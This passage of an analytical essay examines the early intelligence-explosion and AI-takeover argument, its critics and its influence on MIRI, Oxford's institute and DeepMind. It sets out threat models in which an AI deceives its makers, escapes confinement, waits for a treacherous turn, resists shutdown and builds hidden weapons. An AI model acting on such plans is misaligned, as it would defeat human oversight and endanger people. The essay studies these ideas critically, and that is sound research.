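2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

If all three are true, there will be AI++. Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much weaker than Bostrom's suggestion of days. He also allowed for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

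For the step from AI to AI+, he argued that researchers would probably reach human level by a method they could easily improve. Programmers can usually improve a program, and a learning system can be given a better learning algorithm or more training. Human reproduction is not such a method, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain is not obviously one either, because a more exact copy is only more like the original.

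The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. Chalmers pointed out that it depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, the system 49 generations after the first is more than a hundred times as intelligent. Chalmers also gave an example of how the thesis might fail, in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%.

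Chalmers also showed that the argument can start from any ability that helps to create systems with more of that ability, such as programming, as long as increasing it also improves the abilities people care about. Intelligence doesn't have to be a single quantity. An explosion in programming ability would matter much more if it also improved scientific reasoning.

Chalmers used Turing as an example to support proportionality. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that large returns would continue through many generations of machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have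 been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so greater intelligence need not bring greater design ability.

Thorstad adds several reasons to expect growth to slow, one of which is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argues that machines would meet the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

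Yet chips kept improving exponentially throughout that period because companies put far more people and money into the research. Human societies cannot expand their research workforce at that rate indefinitely, but AIs that do research might be able to, since each improvement provides more researchers or better ones. Harder problems still lower p. If research effort grows only in proportion to intelligence, any rise in recalcitrance brings p below 1. To keep p at 1 or above, effort must grow enough faster than intelligence to offset the added difficulty.

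Thorstad's other objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process almost instantaneous but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. The smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Rapid growth can also stop. A model published in 1960 projected that world population would become infinite in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion. These points count strongly against a runaway improvement in hardware, but less against better software, which can run on existing chips.

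Thorstad also argues that abilities grow much more slowly than the computing power behind them. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing had brought only linear gains on the usual measures. In 2024 he wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of AI performance that grew exponentially. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses one that is now available, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The length of the software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time has doubled every four to seven months. But computing power was also growing exponentially, so the trend alone does not show what AI could achieve on a fixed number of chips.

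Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, used Bostrom's formula to argue that an intelligence explosion was unlikely. If effort rises linearly with intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly, the rate of improvement approaches a constant and growth becomes linear, which corresponds to p = 0 in the table. Benthall said Bostrom had not mentioned that recalcitrance might rise, which is unfair because Bostrom had written about diminishing returns in 2000.

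Benthall then asked how far an AI could improve its own ability to predict events, which he considered an essential part of intelligence. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were exact, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It could not sensibly improve the assumptions it held before seeing any data, because it would have no basis for choosing better ones. The remaining way to improve its predictions would be to get better data, which would have to come from the outside world.

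This shows that an AI cannot improve indefinitely just by rewriting itself, but the limits could still be far above human level. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains come close to what physics allows. The point about data is more serious, because an AI that does AI research gets its data from experiments, and experiments need computing power.

### Can software improve itself on a fixed stock of chips?

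Later research has concentrated on a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs accelerate AI research without more chips or human researchers. In 2025 Eth and Davidson expressed the condition for one in terms of a number, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. With more efficient software, the same chips can do the work of more AI researchers.

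An explosion requires r to be above 1. If r is exactly 1, each doubling of total research takes as long as the one before, because the work and the workforce both double. If r is 1.5, the workforce grows by a factor of 2.8 while the work only doubles, so each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last. If r is 0.5, each takes about 40% longer. The dividing line at r = 1 is the same as p = 1 in the earlier equation, but researchers can try to estimate r from records of software progress.

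Eth and Davidson assumed that AI already did all AI research. Tadepalli, who works at the policy institute GovAI, dropped that assumption and separated two kinds of progress: AI can learn to do a larger share of research tasks, or it can do more work per chip on tasks it can already do. He argues that an explosion needs both. Otherwise, the model would imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that still need people would limit progress, while expanding the range of tasks alone would spread the same chips over more and more work.

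Tadepalli's central estimate of the return is 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the likelier obstacle. The 95% interval for efficiency is wide, from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. If efficiency sets the pace, a return of 1.07 means that each doubling of total research takes only about 5% less time than the last. At 2.52, each would take about a third as long as the last. The 49% therefore includes explosions more gradual than the sudden takeoff that early writers had in mind.

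Tadepalli found that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would do more to settle whether an explosion occurs than knowing all his other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of his simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The research group Epoch AI has estimated the returns to research for several kinds of software, including chess programs. It notes in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* that progress is rarely recorded at frequent intervals.

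His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need to run experiments and train new systems. Many economists think this need would prevent an explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines their objection. Under one standard formula, in which thinking can only partly replace computing, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster. That limit would rule out an explosion in the strict sense, but a year's progress would still take only about 12 days at the maximum speed. A real project would have fewer researchers and so would not reach that speed.

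Whether AI research can keep accelerating depends on how easily researchers can make up for scarce computing by thinking harder, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, research can keep accelerating on better thinking alone, but if it is below 1, the shortage of computing eventually holds research back. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

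Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two economic models. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If all computing is equally useful for research, this implies an elasticity of 2.58, and an intelligence explosion remains possible. But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the most advanced AI models, and the cost of those experiments rose faster than wages because the AI models kept growing. On that assumption, the estimated elasticity is about zero, so extra thinking would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

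Some software improvements may also depend on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that rapid software progress may therefore require ever larger training runs, which would make an explosion less likely. It also finds that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software had been improving, which would make one more likely. Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear and thinks automated researchers might find a way around the shortage.

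*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence, and Whitfill and Wu's data illustrate the problem. They had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Their only figure for how companies divided computing between research and training came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. In effect, this treats the number of large experiments a company could run as constant for a decade. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio changed a lot, their estimate of about zero could be badly wrong.

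## How was greater intelligence supposed to become control of the world?

An intelligence explosion would produce a very capable machine running on somebody's computers. To control the world, the machine would still have to obtain the means to act and defeat or get around everyone who objected. Early writers expected it to do this mainly by inventing technology that nobody else could match, and by hiding its intentions until the technology was ready.

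### How Bostrom's view developed

At first Bostrom mostly assumed that intelligence would bring power. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he warned that people might give the first superintelligence goals that led it to annihilate humanity, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". He offered a reason only when he discussed uploads, human minds copied into computers. An upload that kept making itself smarter might become very powerful by rapidly inventing new technologies or perfecting designs for nanotechnology. In his rough ranking of the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth.

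Three years later, in the paper that defined a singleton, Bostrom judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, though not necessarily through AI. His main evidence was the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He thought a singleton might also arise if a terrible war built support for a world government, or if all advanced cultures came to share the same values. Another possible route was a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology. Whoever had such a lead could use it to stop others from catching up, and surveillance and mind control might then make their rule permanent.

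By 2014 Bostrom was calling such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. Its holder might choose not to use it, as the United States did while it alone had a practical way to deliver atomic bombs. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI might make world domination possible, some senior American officers advocated a preventive war on the Soviet Union, but President Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill.

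Bostrom thought a machine might show less restraint. People rarely bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not usually risk all its territory for a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold. A machine that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would consider both bets fair and would take either at slightly better odds.

*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology and might plausibly choose to. A germ weapon that would kill 99% of humanity could therefore be decisive for a terrorist group but not for a democracy, which would not plausibly choose to use it.

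### The six superpowers

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI might use to take over.

| Superpower | What an AI could do with it |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Plan for distant goals and overcome intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Recruit human supporters, or persuade its keepers to release it |
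| Hacking | Take over computers, steal money, hijack infrastructure or military robots |
| Technology research | Design weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence, services and hardware |

An AI would not need all six abilities at the start. If it could amplify its own intelligence, it could acquire the rest. An AI that was brilliant at strategy might acquire the others indirectly, for instance by making itself the project that human researchers most wanted to improve.

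In Bostrom's definition, an AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, as Katja Grace explains in *Superintelligence 8*, another part of the reading guide to his book. An AI ten times as good as the best human hacker would not qualify if the world's security experts, using all their software, could together keep it out.

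This standard makes step 4 much easier to believe, because an AI that could out-plan, out-hack and out-invent everyone else combined would very probably win. But it also makes the superpowers much harder to reach, and the takeover story gives little guidance about an AI that is merely better than any single person.

### The takeover, stage by stage

Bostrom's story has four stages. In the first, researchers build a "seed AI", a program that can help improve its own design. The researchers do most of the work initially, and the AI gradually takes over more of it. This stage requires little beyond step 1.

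In the second stage the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and an intelligence explosion follows. By the end it is strongly superintelligent and has developed whatever superpowers it lacked. Bostrom argued for this, but his argument depends on improvements staying easy enough to find, and researchers still disagree about whether they would.

The AI then prepares in secret. It makes a robust long-term plan and pretends to cooperate so that nobody shuts it down. If its makers have confined it, it escapes by hacking or by persuading someone to let it out. Bostrom had a good argument for expecting this secrecy, since any agent with a plan that people would block has a reason to conceal it. He mostly assumed that the concealment would succeed, even though the AI must obtain money, computers and helpers without alerting its makers, the police or any other AI that is watching.

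In the last stage, the AI is strong enough to act openly. Bostrom suggested that it might begin by striking humanity with a weapon it had already spread around the world in secret. In his example, tiny factories on every square metre of the Earth suddenly produce nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. He also mentioned less exotic methods, such as manipulating elections and financial markets or taking control of weapons people had built. This stage depends mainly on the assumptions that a decisive weapon is possible and that the AI could build it unnoticed.

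Bostrom wrote that one could predict the general result without knowing how a superintelligence would bring it about, at least "in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures. Yudkowsky has compared this to an amateur playing chess against a champion. The amateur cannot predict the champion's moves but can predict who will win. The comparison is fair only if both sides start with similar resources. A champion who began without a queen or rooks could lose to a decent club player, and an AI with no money, body or legal rights would also start far behind.

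### Why nanotechnology mattered

Yudkowsky described the same kind of takeover in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, and Bostrom retold his example in *Superintelligence*. An AI works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make such molecules to order and post them in vials. It then gets someone to mix the contents by paying, blackmailing or tricking them. The resulting proteins form a crude molecular machine that follows instructions, perhaps delivered as sound from a loudspeaker, and builds better machines. Yudkowsky imagined the process might take about a week.

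Nanotechnology would solve several problems for the AI. A mind that thinks a million times faster than people gains little if it must wait for humans to carry out its plans, and molecular machines would let it act at closer to its own speed. The machines could also copy themselves from a tiny starting supply, so the AI would not need a large factory that people might discover. And they could replace the people who run power stations and make computer chips, so an AI that killed everyone would not soon lose its electricity.

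Both writers treated nanotechnology as an example of what a superintelligence might invent, and Yudkowsky accepted that another fast way of acting on the world would work. But their most dramatic claims, that a takeover could happen within days and without human help, depend on nanotechnology or something very like it. Nobody has shown that nanomachines can be built in a week from mail-order proteins. Each stage would probably need experiments, and failed experiments take time however quickly the designer thinks.

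*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* is more cautious. It starts from the idea that an early superintelligence would develop technologies people already foresee before unknown ones. H. G. Wells, for instance, foresaw atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some thirty years before anyone built one. The essay's candidates include drone swarms, biological weapons, cyberweapons and control of industry, as well as nanotechnology.

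Any of these would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, which works if a country can survive a first strike, is willing to retaliate and can do damage that the attacker cares about. An AI might destroy its opponent's missiles and submarines, kill the leaders who could order a reply, or shoot the missiles down. It might also be hard to deter if it did not care whether cities were destroyed. The attacker would have to be confident of defeating every nuclear power at once, which is much harder than defeating one. According to the essay, armed forces may also struggle to adopt a new weapon, and the weapon may fail on first use.

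### Why the winner's goals would be bad

The power to take over does not by itself make a machine dangerous, so the early argument also relied on the idea that intelligence does not determine a system's goals. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he meant skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and a system can have that skill whether its goal is to cure malaria or to count grains of sand.

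Some philosophers disagree. As *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, one tradition going back to Immanuel Kant holds that a more rational being would understand morality better and be better able to act on it. If that were true of machines, a superintelligent one might be benevolent. But a machine could understand what people consider right and have no motive to do it, just as a fraudster can understand honesty. Bostrom's thesis is more plausible on this point, although it shows only that bad goals are possible.

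Bostrom thought harmful goals were likely because people would find good ones hard to specify. If programmers told a superintelligence to make people smile, it might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. He called this "perverse instantiation", meaning that the machine satisfies the stated goal in a way its makers would hate.

Even a harmless goal might lead to dangerous behaviour. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro illustrated this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not win while it was off. It would also have a reason to break into other machines, because more computing power would improve its play, and to stop its owners from giving it a new goal, because it would then win fewer games. Omohundro expected such tendencies to appear unless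 designers took special care to counteract them.

Bostrom's 2012 paper lists similar "convergent instrumental" goals, which are useful steps towards almost any final goal. They are survival, keeping the same final goal, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. None of them requires feelings or a wish to dominate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the belief that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to be a threat as a common misconception. It adds that competition might also favour systems that accumulate power.

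Bostrom argued that a modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might not prevent this, because the machine could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly and so might keep acquiring resources to check. Its designers could tell it to stop at 95% certainty, but Bostrom answered that this would not rule out an extreme plan, since taking over the world's factories is also a way to reach 95% certainty. This second argument is weaker, because a system that needs only 95% certainty has many easier plans available and no particular reason to choose that one.

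A machine could also have a reason to seek power without having a sufficient reason to seize it. Most people would like more money but do not rob banks, partly because they would probably be caught. Similarly, a machine with ordinary abilities would do better by trading with people than by fighting them. If it had a decisive strategic advantage, however, it would lose little by fighting. Step 5 is therefore much more convincing if step 4 is true.

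### Waiting until it can win

Whether a treacherous turn makes sense for a machine depends on how much it gains by waiting. Suppose a machine whose goal is to take over has a 10% chance of success if it tries today and an 80% chance if it tries in a year, and it can't try again if it fails. If it has a 90% chance of lasting the year undetected and unchanged, waiting raises its chance of success to 72% (0.9 × 0.8), so it should wait.

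The answer changes if developers often retrain or replace their systems. If a system has only a 10% chance of lasting the year, waiting gives it an 8% chance of success, and it does better to act at once, even though it would probably fail. A failed attempt would warn its developers. So a treacherous turn is most likely when a system expects to grow much stronger before anyone changes its goals, as it would in a fast takeoff.

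Bostrom suggested that the machine might even accept being shut down if it expected its makers to give its successor a similar goal. It might malfunction in an interesting and reassuring way, so that the engineers who examined it would believe they had learned something important and trust the next system more.

He also worried that people would draw the wrong lesson from experience. In one of his scenarios, early driverless cars crash and early military drones hit the wrong targets, and both become safer as they become smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Developers then test a much more capable system in a confined environment. It behaves perfectly, but a system with bad goals would do the same if it understood that it was being tested.

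This applies only to systems that can recognise a test, have goals that extend beyond it and can keep up the pretence. The scenario works best if a system acquires all three traits before anyone notices any of them, which is why Adamczewski thinks it relies on a discontinuity.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Many critics accept that machines may become very intelligent but deny that this would give them control. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, argues that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, the most intelligent people alive would be leaders such as Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. If it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists should run the world, but they do not. In his view, power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. A president, for example, is powerful because hundreds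 of millions of people consider the government legitimate.

Human history partly supports this. People have had roughly modern brains for well over a hundred thousand years, but for most of that time they had little power over nature. They gained that power by accumulating knowledge and forming larger societies. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died poor, while a country with many people like him built an empire.

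The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) developed the objection further in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that what matters is a system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and that greater capability does not automatically bring power. Companies and governments decide which systems may move money, operate machinery or issue orders. People also use AI themselves, so an AI should be compared with people equipped with AI.

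Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both tasks involve a lot of uncertainty that no amount of thinking can remove. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) applies the same point to superintelligence in general, since even the best analyst can get only limited insight from poor data about a chaotic process. If this is right, AI may never be much better than the best human teams at two of Bostrom's superpowers, strategising and social manipulation.

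The writer Scott Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He argued that evolution had never selected people for accurate political forecasts, so there was no reason to think human forecasting had reached the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that human ability depends on tools and training as well as biology, and that forecasting, unlike chess, does not improve much with extra computation.

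The prediction about persuasion would matter less to a takeover than it seems, because an AI would seldom need people to act against their own interests. The person who mixes the vials in Yudkowsky's story may just be doing a well-paid job. The machine Good described in 1970 likewise gained control by recommending high pay for its operators.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the objection in a form that doesn't depend on AI being weak. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They reject what they call technological determinism, the view that a superintelligence would overcome all such obstacles.

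This is a good reason to expect the legal uses of AI to spread slowly, but it is weaker evidence about a takeover. Clinical trial rules delay a company that wants to sell a medicine, but they don't delay someone who wants to make a poison. Physical obstacles affect both, because a criminal also has to run experiments and obtain materials. Institutions can help most by limiting what an AI system can access. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI this way even without solving the alignment problem, but their plan requires companies to maintain the limits when rivals gain an advantage by loosening them.

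In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes "power to" from "power over". A machine that can cure a disease has the power to do something new, which may benefit people. It has power over people only if it can make them do what it wants or stop them doing what they want. The early argument needs a further reason to think that a machine would turn its power to do things into power over people.

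### Speed, numbers and conquest

The main reply to these critics is that an AI would be more like a large group than one clever person. A company with enough chips could run 100,000 copies of a system, each thinking ten times as fast as a human. Working day and night, they would do as much in a year as more than four million full-time employees. One of Patel's readers similarly replied to his essay that humans on the savannah need a large group to be strong, but an AI that can copy itself and share its memories is already a group. It would also start with most of the knowledge that people have written down, so it would not need thousands of years to accumulate it.

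Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary business, which he considers more realistic than one AI outthinking the world. AIs would then gain a great deal of power without secret weapons, but probably in public and across many firms.

Small groups have also defeated much larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that the Spanish and Portuguese conquests are precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. In India, Robert Clive of the East India Company won the battle of Plassey in 1757 with about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000.

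Better weapons only partly explain these conquests. Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders. The Inca empire had just fought a civil war. Clive had secretly arranged for one of the enemy's commanders to stand aside, and most of his own soldiers were Indian. These cases are also famous successes, and many other small expeditions failed.

The conquests count against the idea that a takeover needs nanotechnology or any other miraculous weapon. They also show that institutions do not always protect a society, since Pizarro used the emperor's authority to rule the emperor's subjects. But they support Patel's view that power depends on cooperation, because the invaders won by getting other people to fight for or obey them. An AI that followed their example would need human allies and divisions to exploit, and it could take years to gain control.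 The Spanish also needed the people they conquered to grow food and mine silver. Until machines could run power stations and chip factories without people, an AI would likewise depend on humans and have a strong reason to keep them alive.

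## How did the argument shape the organisations and research that grew up around it?

The early argument led directly to the founding of one research institute, became a main subject of another, and was part of the reason the founders of two large AI companies started them. Their plans, emails and charters often state a step of the argument next to the decision that followed from it. Most of these people accepted steps 1 to 4 and tried to change step 5 by making sure that the winner had good goals, which for several of them meant trying to win themselves.

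### From building superintelligence to making it safe

In the 1990s much of the discussion of superintelligence took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, a mainly American group who hoped that technology would let people live indefinitely, become far more intelligent and settle space. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Robin Hanson all wrote there. In 2000 Yudkowsky, aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its purpose was to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI.

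In September 2000, Yudkowsky put aside a technical guide he was writing, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, to write a short companion paper on how to make such a machine benevolent. The following April, he told the Extropian list that the companion had grown to more than twice the length of the rest of the guide (Yudkowsky 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*).

The finished work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), starts from step 2. Because an AI might pass human level very quickly, Yudkowsky ruled out any safety measure that relied on the machine being fairly stupid, believing something false or staying locked up. Such measures might work at first but would fail once the machine became capable enough. He concluded that the machine had to want to help people and avoid harming them, and he called such a machine a Friendly AI.

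Step 3 made Yudkowsky worry about delay. One of his safety devices was a "controlled ascent", in which the AI would count its own improvements. After 50,000 improvements that no programmer had watched, it would slow down and call for help, and after 51,000 it would stop and wait. But the smaller a project's lead over its rivals, the less time it could wait without losing that lead. Yudkowsky hoped the problem would be manageable, because he expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as much work as the rest of the AI. If computing became so cheap that careless methods worked just as well, he thought humanity might survive a contest between ten leading projects but not between a hundred.

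He also accepted step 4. He thought a Friendly AI would probably become "one underlying operating system for the Solar System", which Bostrom would call a singleton. If many AIs each ran their own territory instead, he argued, one of them would sooner or later attack the others, or torture its own inhabitants behind defences that nobody could break. But he wanted the AI, rather than its programmers, to decide whether taking this role would be right.

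Yudkowsky opposed both regulation and a ban. He thought legislators would choose rules that sounded reassuring but did not work, and that a ban would give the lead to countries or groups that cared less about safety. He preferred "selective support", which meant speeding up the technology one wanted to arrive first. He gave this as the Institute's reason for starting its own Friendly AI project.

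### Why theory had to come before building

Engineers usually learn from failure, but steps 2 and 3 together imply that they could not correct the first superintelligence. They would therefore have to succeed on the first attempt, and to understand what they were building before they switched it on.

By 2004 this reasoning had made Yudkowsky much gloomier. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he wrote that wiping out humanity was an easier problem than building a Friendly AI. Researchers could wipe out humanity by trying things until something began to improve itself, without knowing why it worked. Faster computers would make this easier but would not help at all with Friendliness. His project would have to work out the theory and build a Friendly AI before anyone else built a machine that could improve itself but was not Friendly.

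It would then need a goal to give the machine. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instruction but not get him the diamond. The AI would correct everyone's wishes in this way, and act only where the corrected wishes agreed.

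A strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, so this would not be a majority vote. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the AI would have to stop safely, in a way its programmers could see.

The proposal makes most sense if one AI will have the power to decide for everybody. If power were spread among several AIs, people could give them different goals, and nobody would need a single answer for the whole species. Yudkowsky himself thought it was too early to argue about the goal. He compared people who did so to revolutionaries writing a constitution in cafés before they have won a battle.

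The harder problem was making any goal last while the machine rewrote itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010), the Institute's summary of its case, pointed out that an AI might need to make a million changes to its own code without one catastrophic error. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all million changes. For a 99% chance, the risk from each change would have to be about one in a hundred million. No practical amount of testing could show that the risk was that low, so the Institute looked for mathematical guarantees.

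The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and a problem it worked on that year illustrates its research. In this problem, an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act safely. The successor will act whenever it finds its own proof that an action is safe, so the first AI must prove that such proofs can be trusted. If both use the same axioms, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb is an obstacle. It implies that a consistent set of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it already proves. The AI could still trust a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the last.

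MIRI's researchers also studied how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and how to design an AI that would let people switch it off. In a 2015 paper on the second problem, they found that none of the designs they considered met all their requirements. Much of this work assumed that a dangerous AI would reason explicitly about its goals and rewrite its own code. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks shaped by training, and neither the systems nor their developers have proofs about how the systems will behave.

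In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, announced that the institute would keep most of its new research private by default. He feared that ideas useful for alignment might also help others build powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to make it safe. His reasoning applied step 3 to publishing, since a discovery is dangerous if a less careful project can use it to get ahead. The policy also stopped outsiders from checking the work. Two years later MIRI reported that the research had largely failed.

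In 2023 MIRI turned to campaigning publicly for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky had called such a halt "implausible to the point of impossibility", but he had come to think that the alternative, solving alignment in time, was even less likely.

### Pivotal acts

A project that builds a safe AI first still has a problem if a careless project can finish its own a few months later. Yudkowsky's answer in the 2010s was a "pivotal act", a single use of AI that would leave nobody able to destroy the world with another AI. His best-known example, from 2022, was to have an AI destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI. He said he meant this to illustrate how drastic the act might have to be, and that it was not his actual plan.

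A pivotal act is a defensive use of step 4. The project would need enough of an advantage to overrule every government and company on one matter, but it would not have to govern the world afterwards. A pivotal act would also require less alignment than Coherent Extrapolated Volition, because an AI can carry out one limited task without understanding everything people value.

The researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that planning such an act would make the world more dangerous. Governments and rival companies would have good reason to fear a laboratory that intended to force its will on them, and might speed up their own AI development or attack the laboratory. Critch preferred to have legitimate institutions enforce limits on AI. His objection is strong if there is time to build those institutions, but much weaker if an AI takeoff lasts only days.

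### Oxford and the reception of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study the largest risks to humanity and its long-term prospects. AI was only one of its subjects, along with pandemics, nanotechnology and the copying of human brains into computers. The institute brought the early argument into academia and extended it from machine design to politics.

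*Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published through the institute in 2013, turned step 3 into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and precautions slow them down. The winner's AI is more likely to cause a disaster if the winner took fewer precautions. The danger could rise with the number of teams and their hostility to one another. Surprisingly, it also rose when teams knew more about each other's abilities. These results depend on the model's assumption that finishing first matters enormously, so they have little bearing on a world where several companies can succeed side by side.

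The institute's work on AI policy grew into GovAI, which became independent in 2021. The Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and it later declined to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024 after years of administrative conflict, not because it rejected Bostrom's ideas.

*Superintelligence* had reached a far wider audience ten years earlier. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He also gave $10 million for AI safety research. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, said that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He described Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

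Many AI researchers were unimpressed by the argument. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked leading members of the field's main scientific society when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5% thought it was more than 25 years away and 25% thought it would never arrive. Etzioni took this as evidence that the danger was remote, but he had asked only about timing, and someone who expected superintelligence in 2060 could still accept every step of the argument.

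### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg already had links to Yudkowsky's circle. Around 2000 he had worked for Webmind, whose chief technology officer, Ben Goertzel, endorsed *Creating Friendly AI*. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), ended with a discussion of the dangers, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch awarded him a prize for his research.

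In 2010 Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. On the same trip they met Peter Thiel, an investor and one of the Institute's main donors, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. The following year Legg told an interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered germ.

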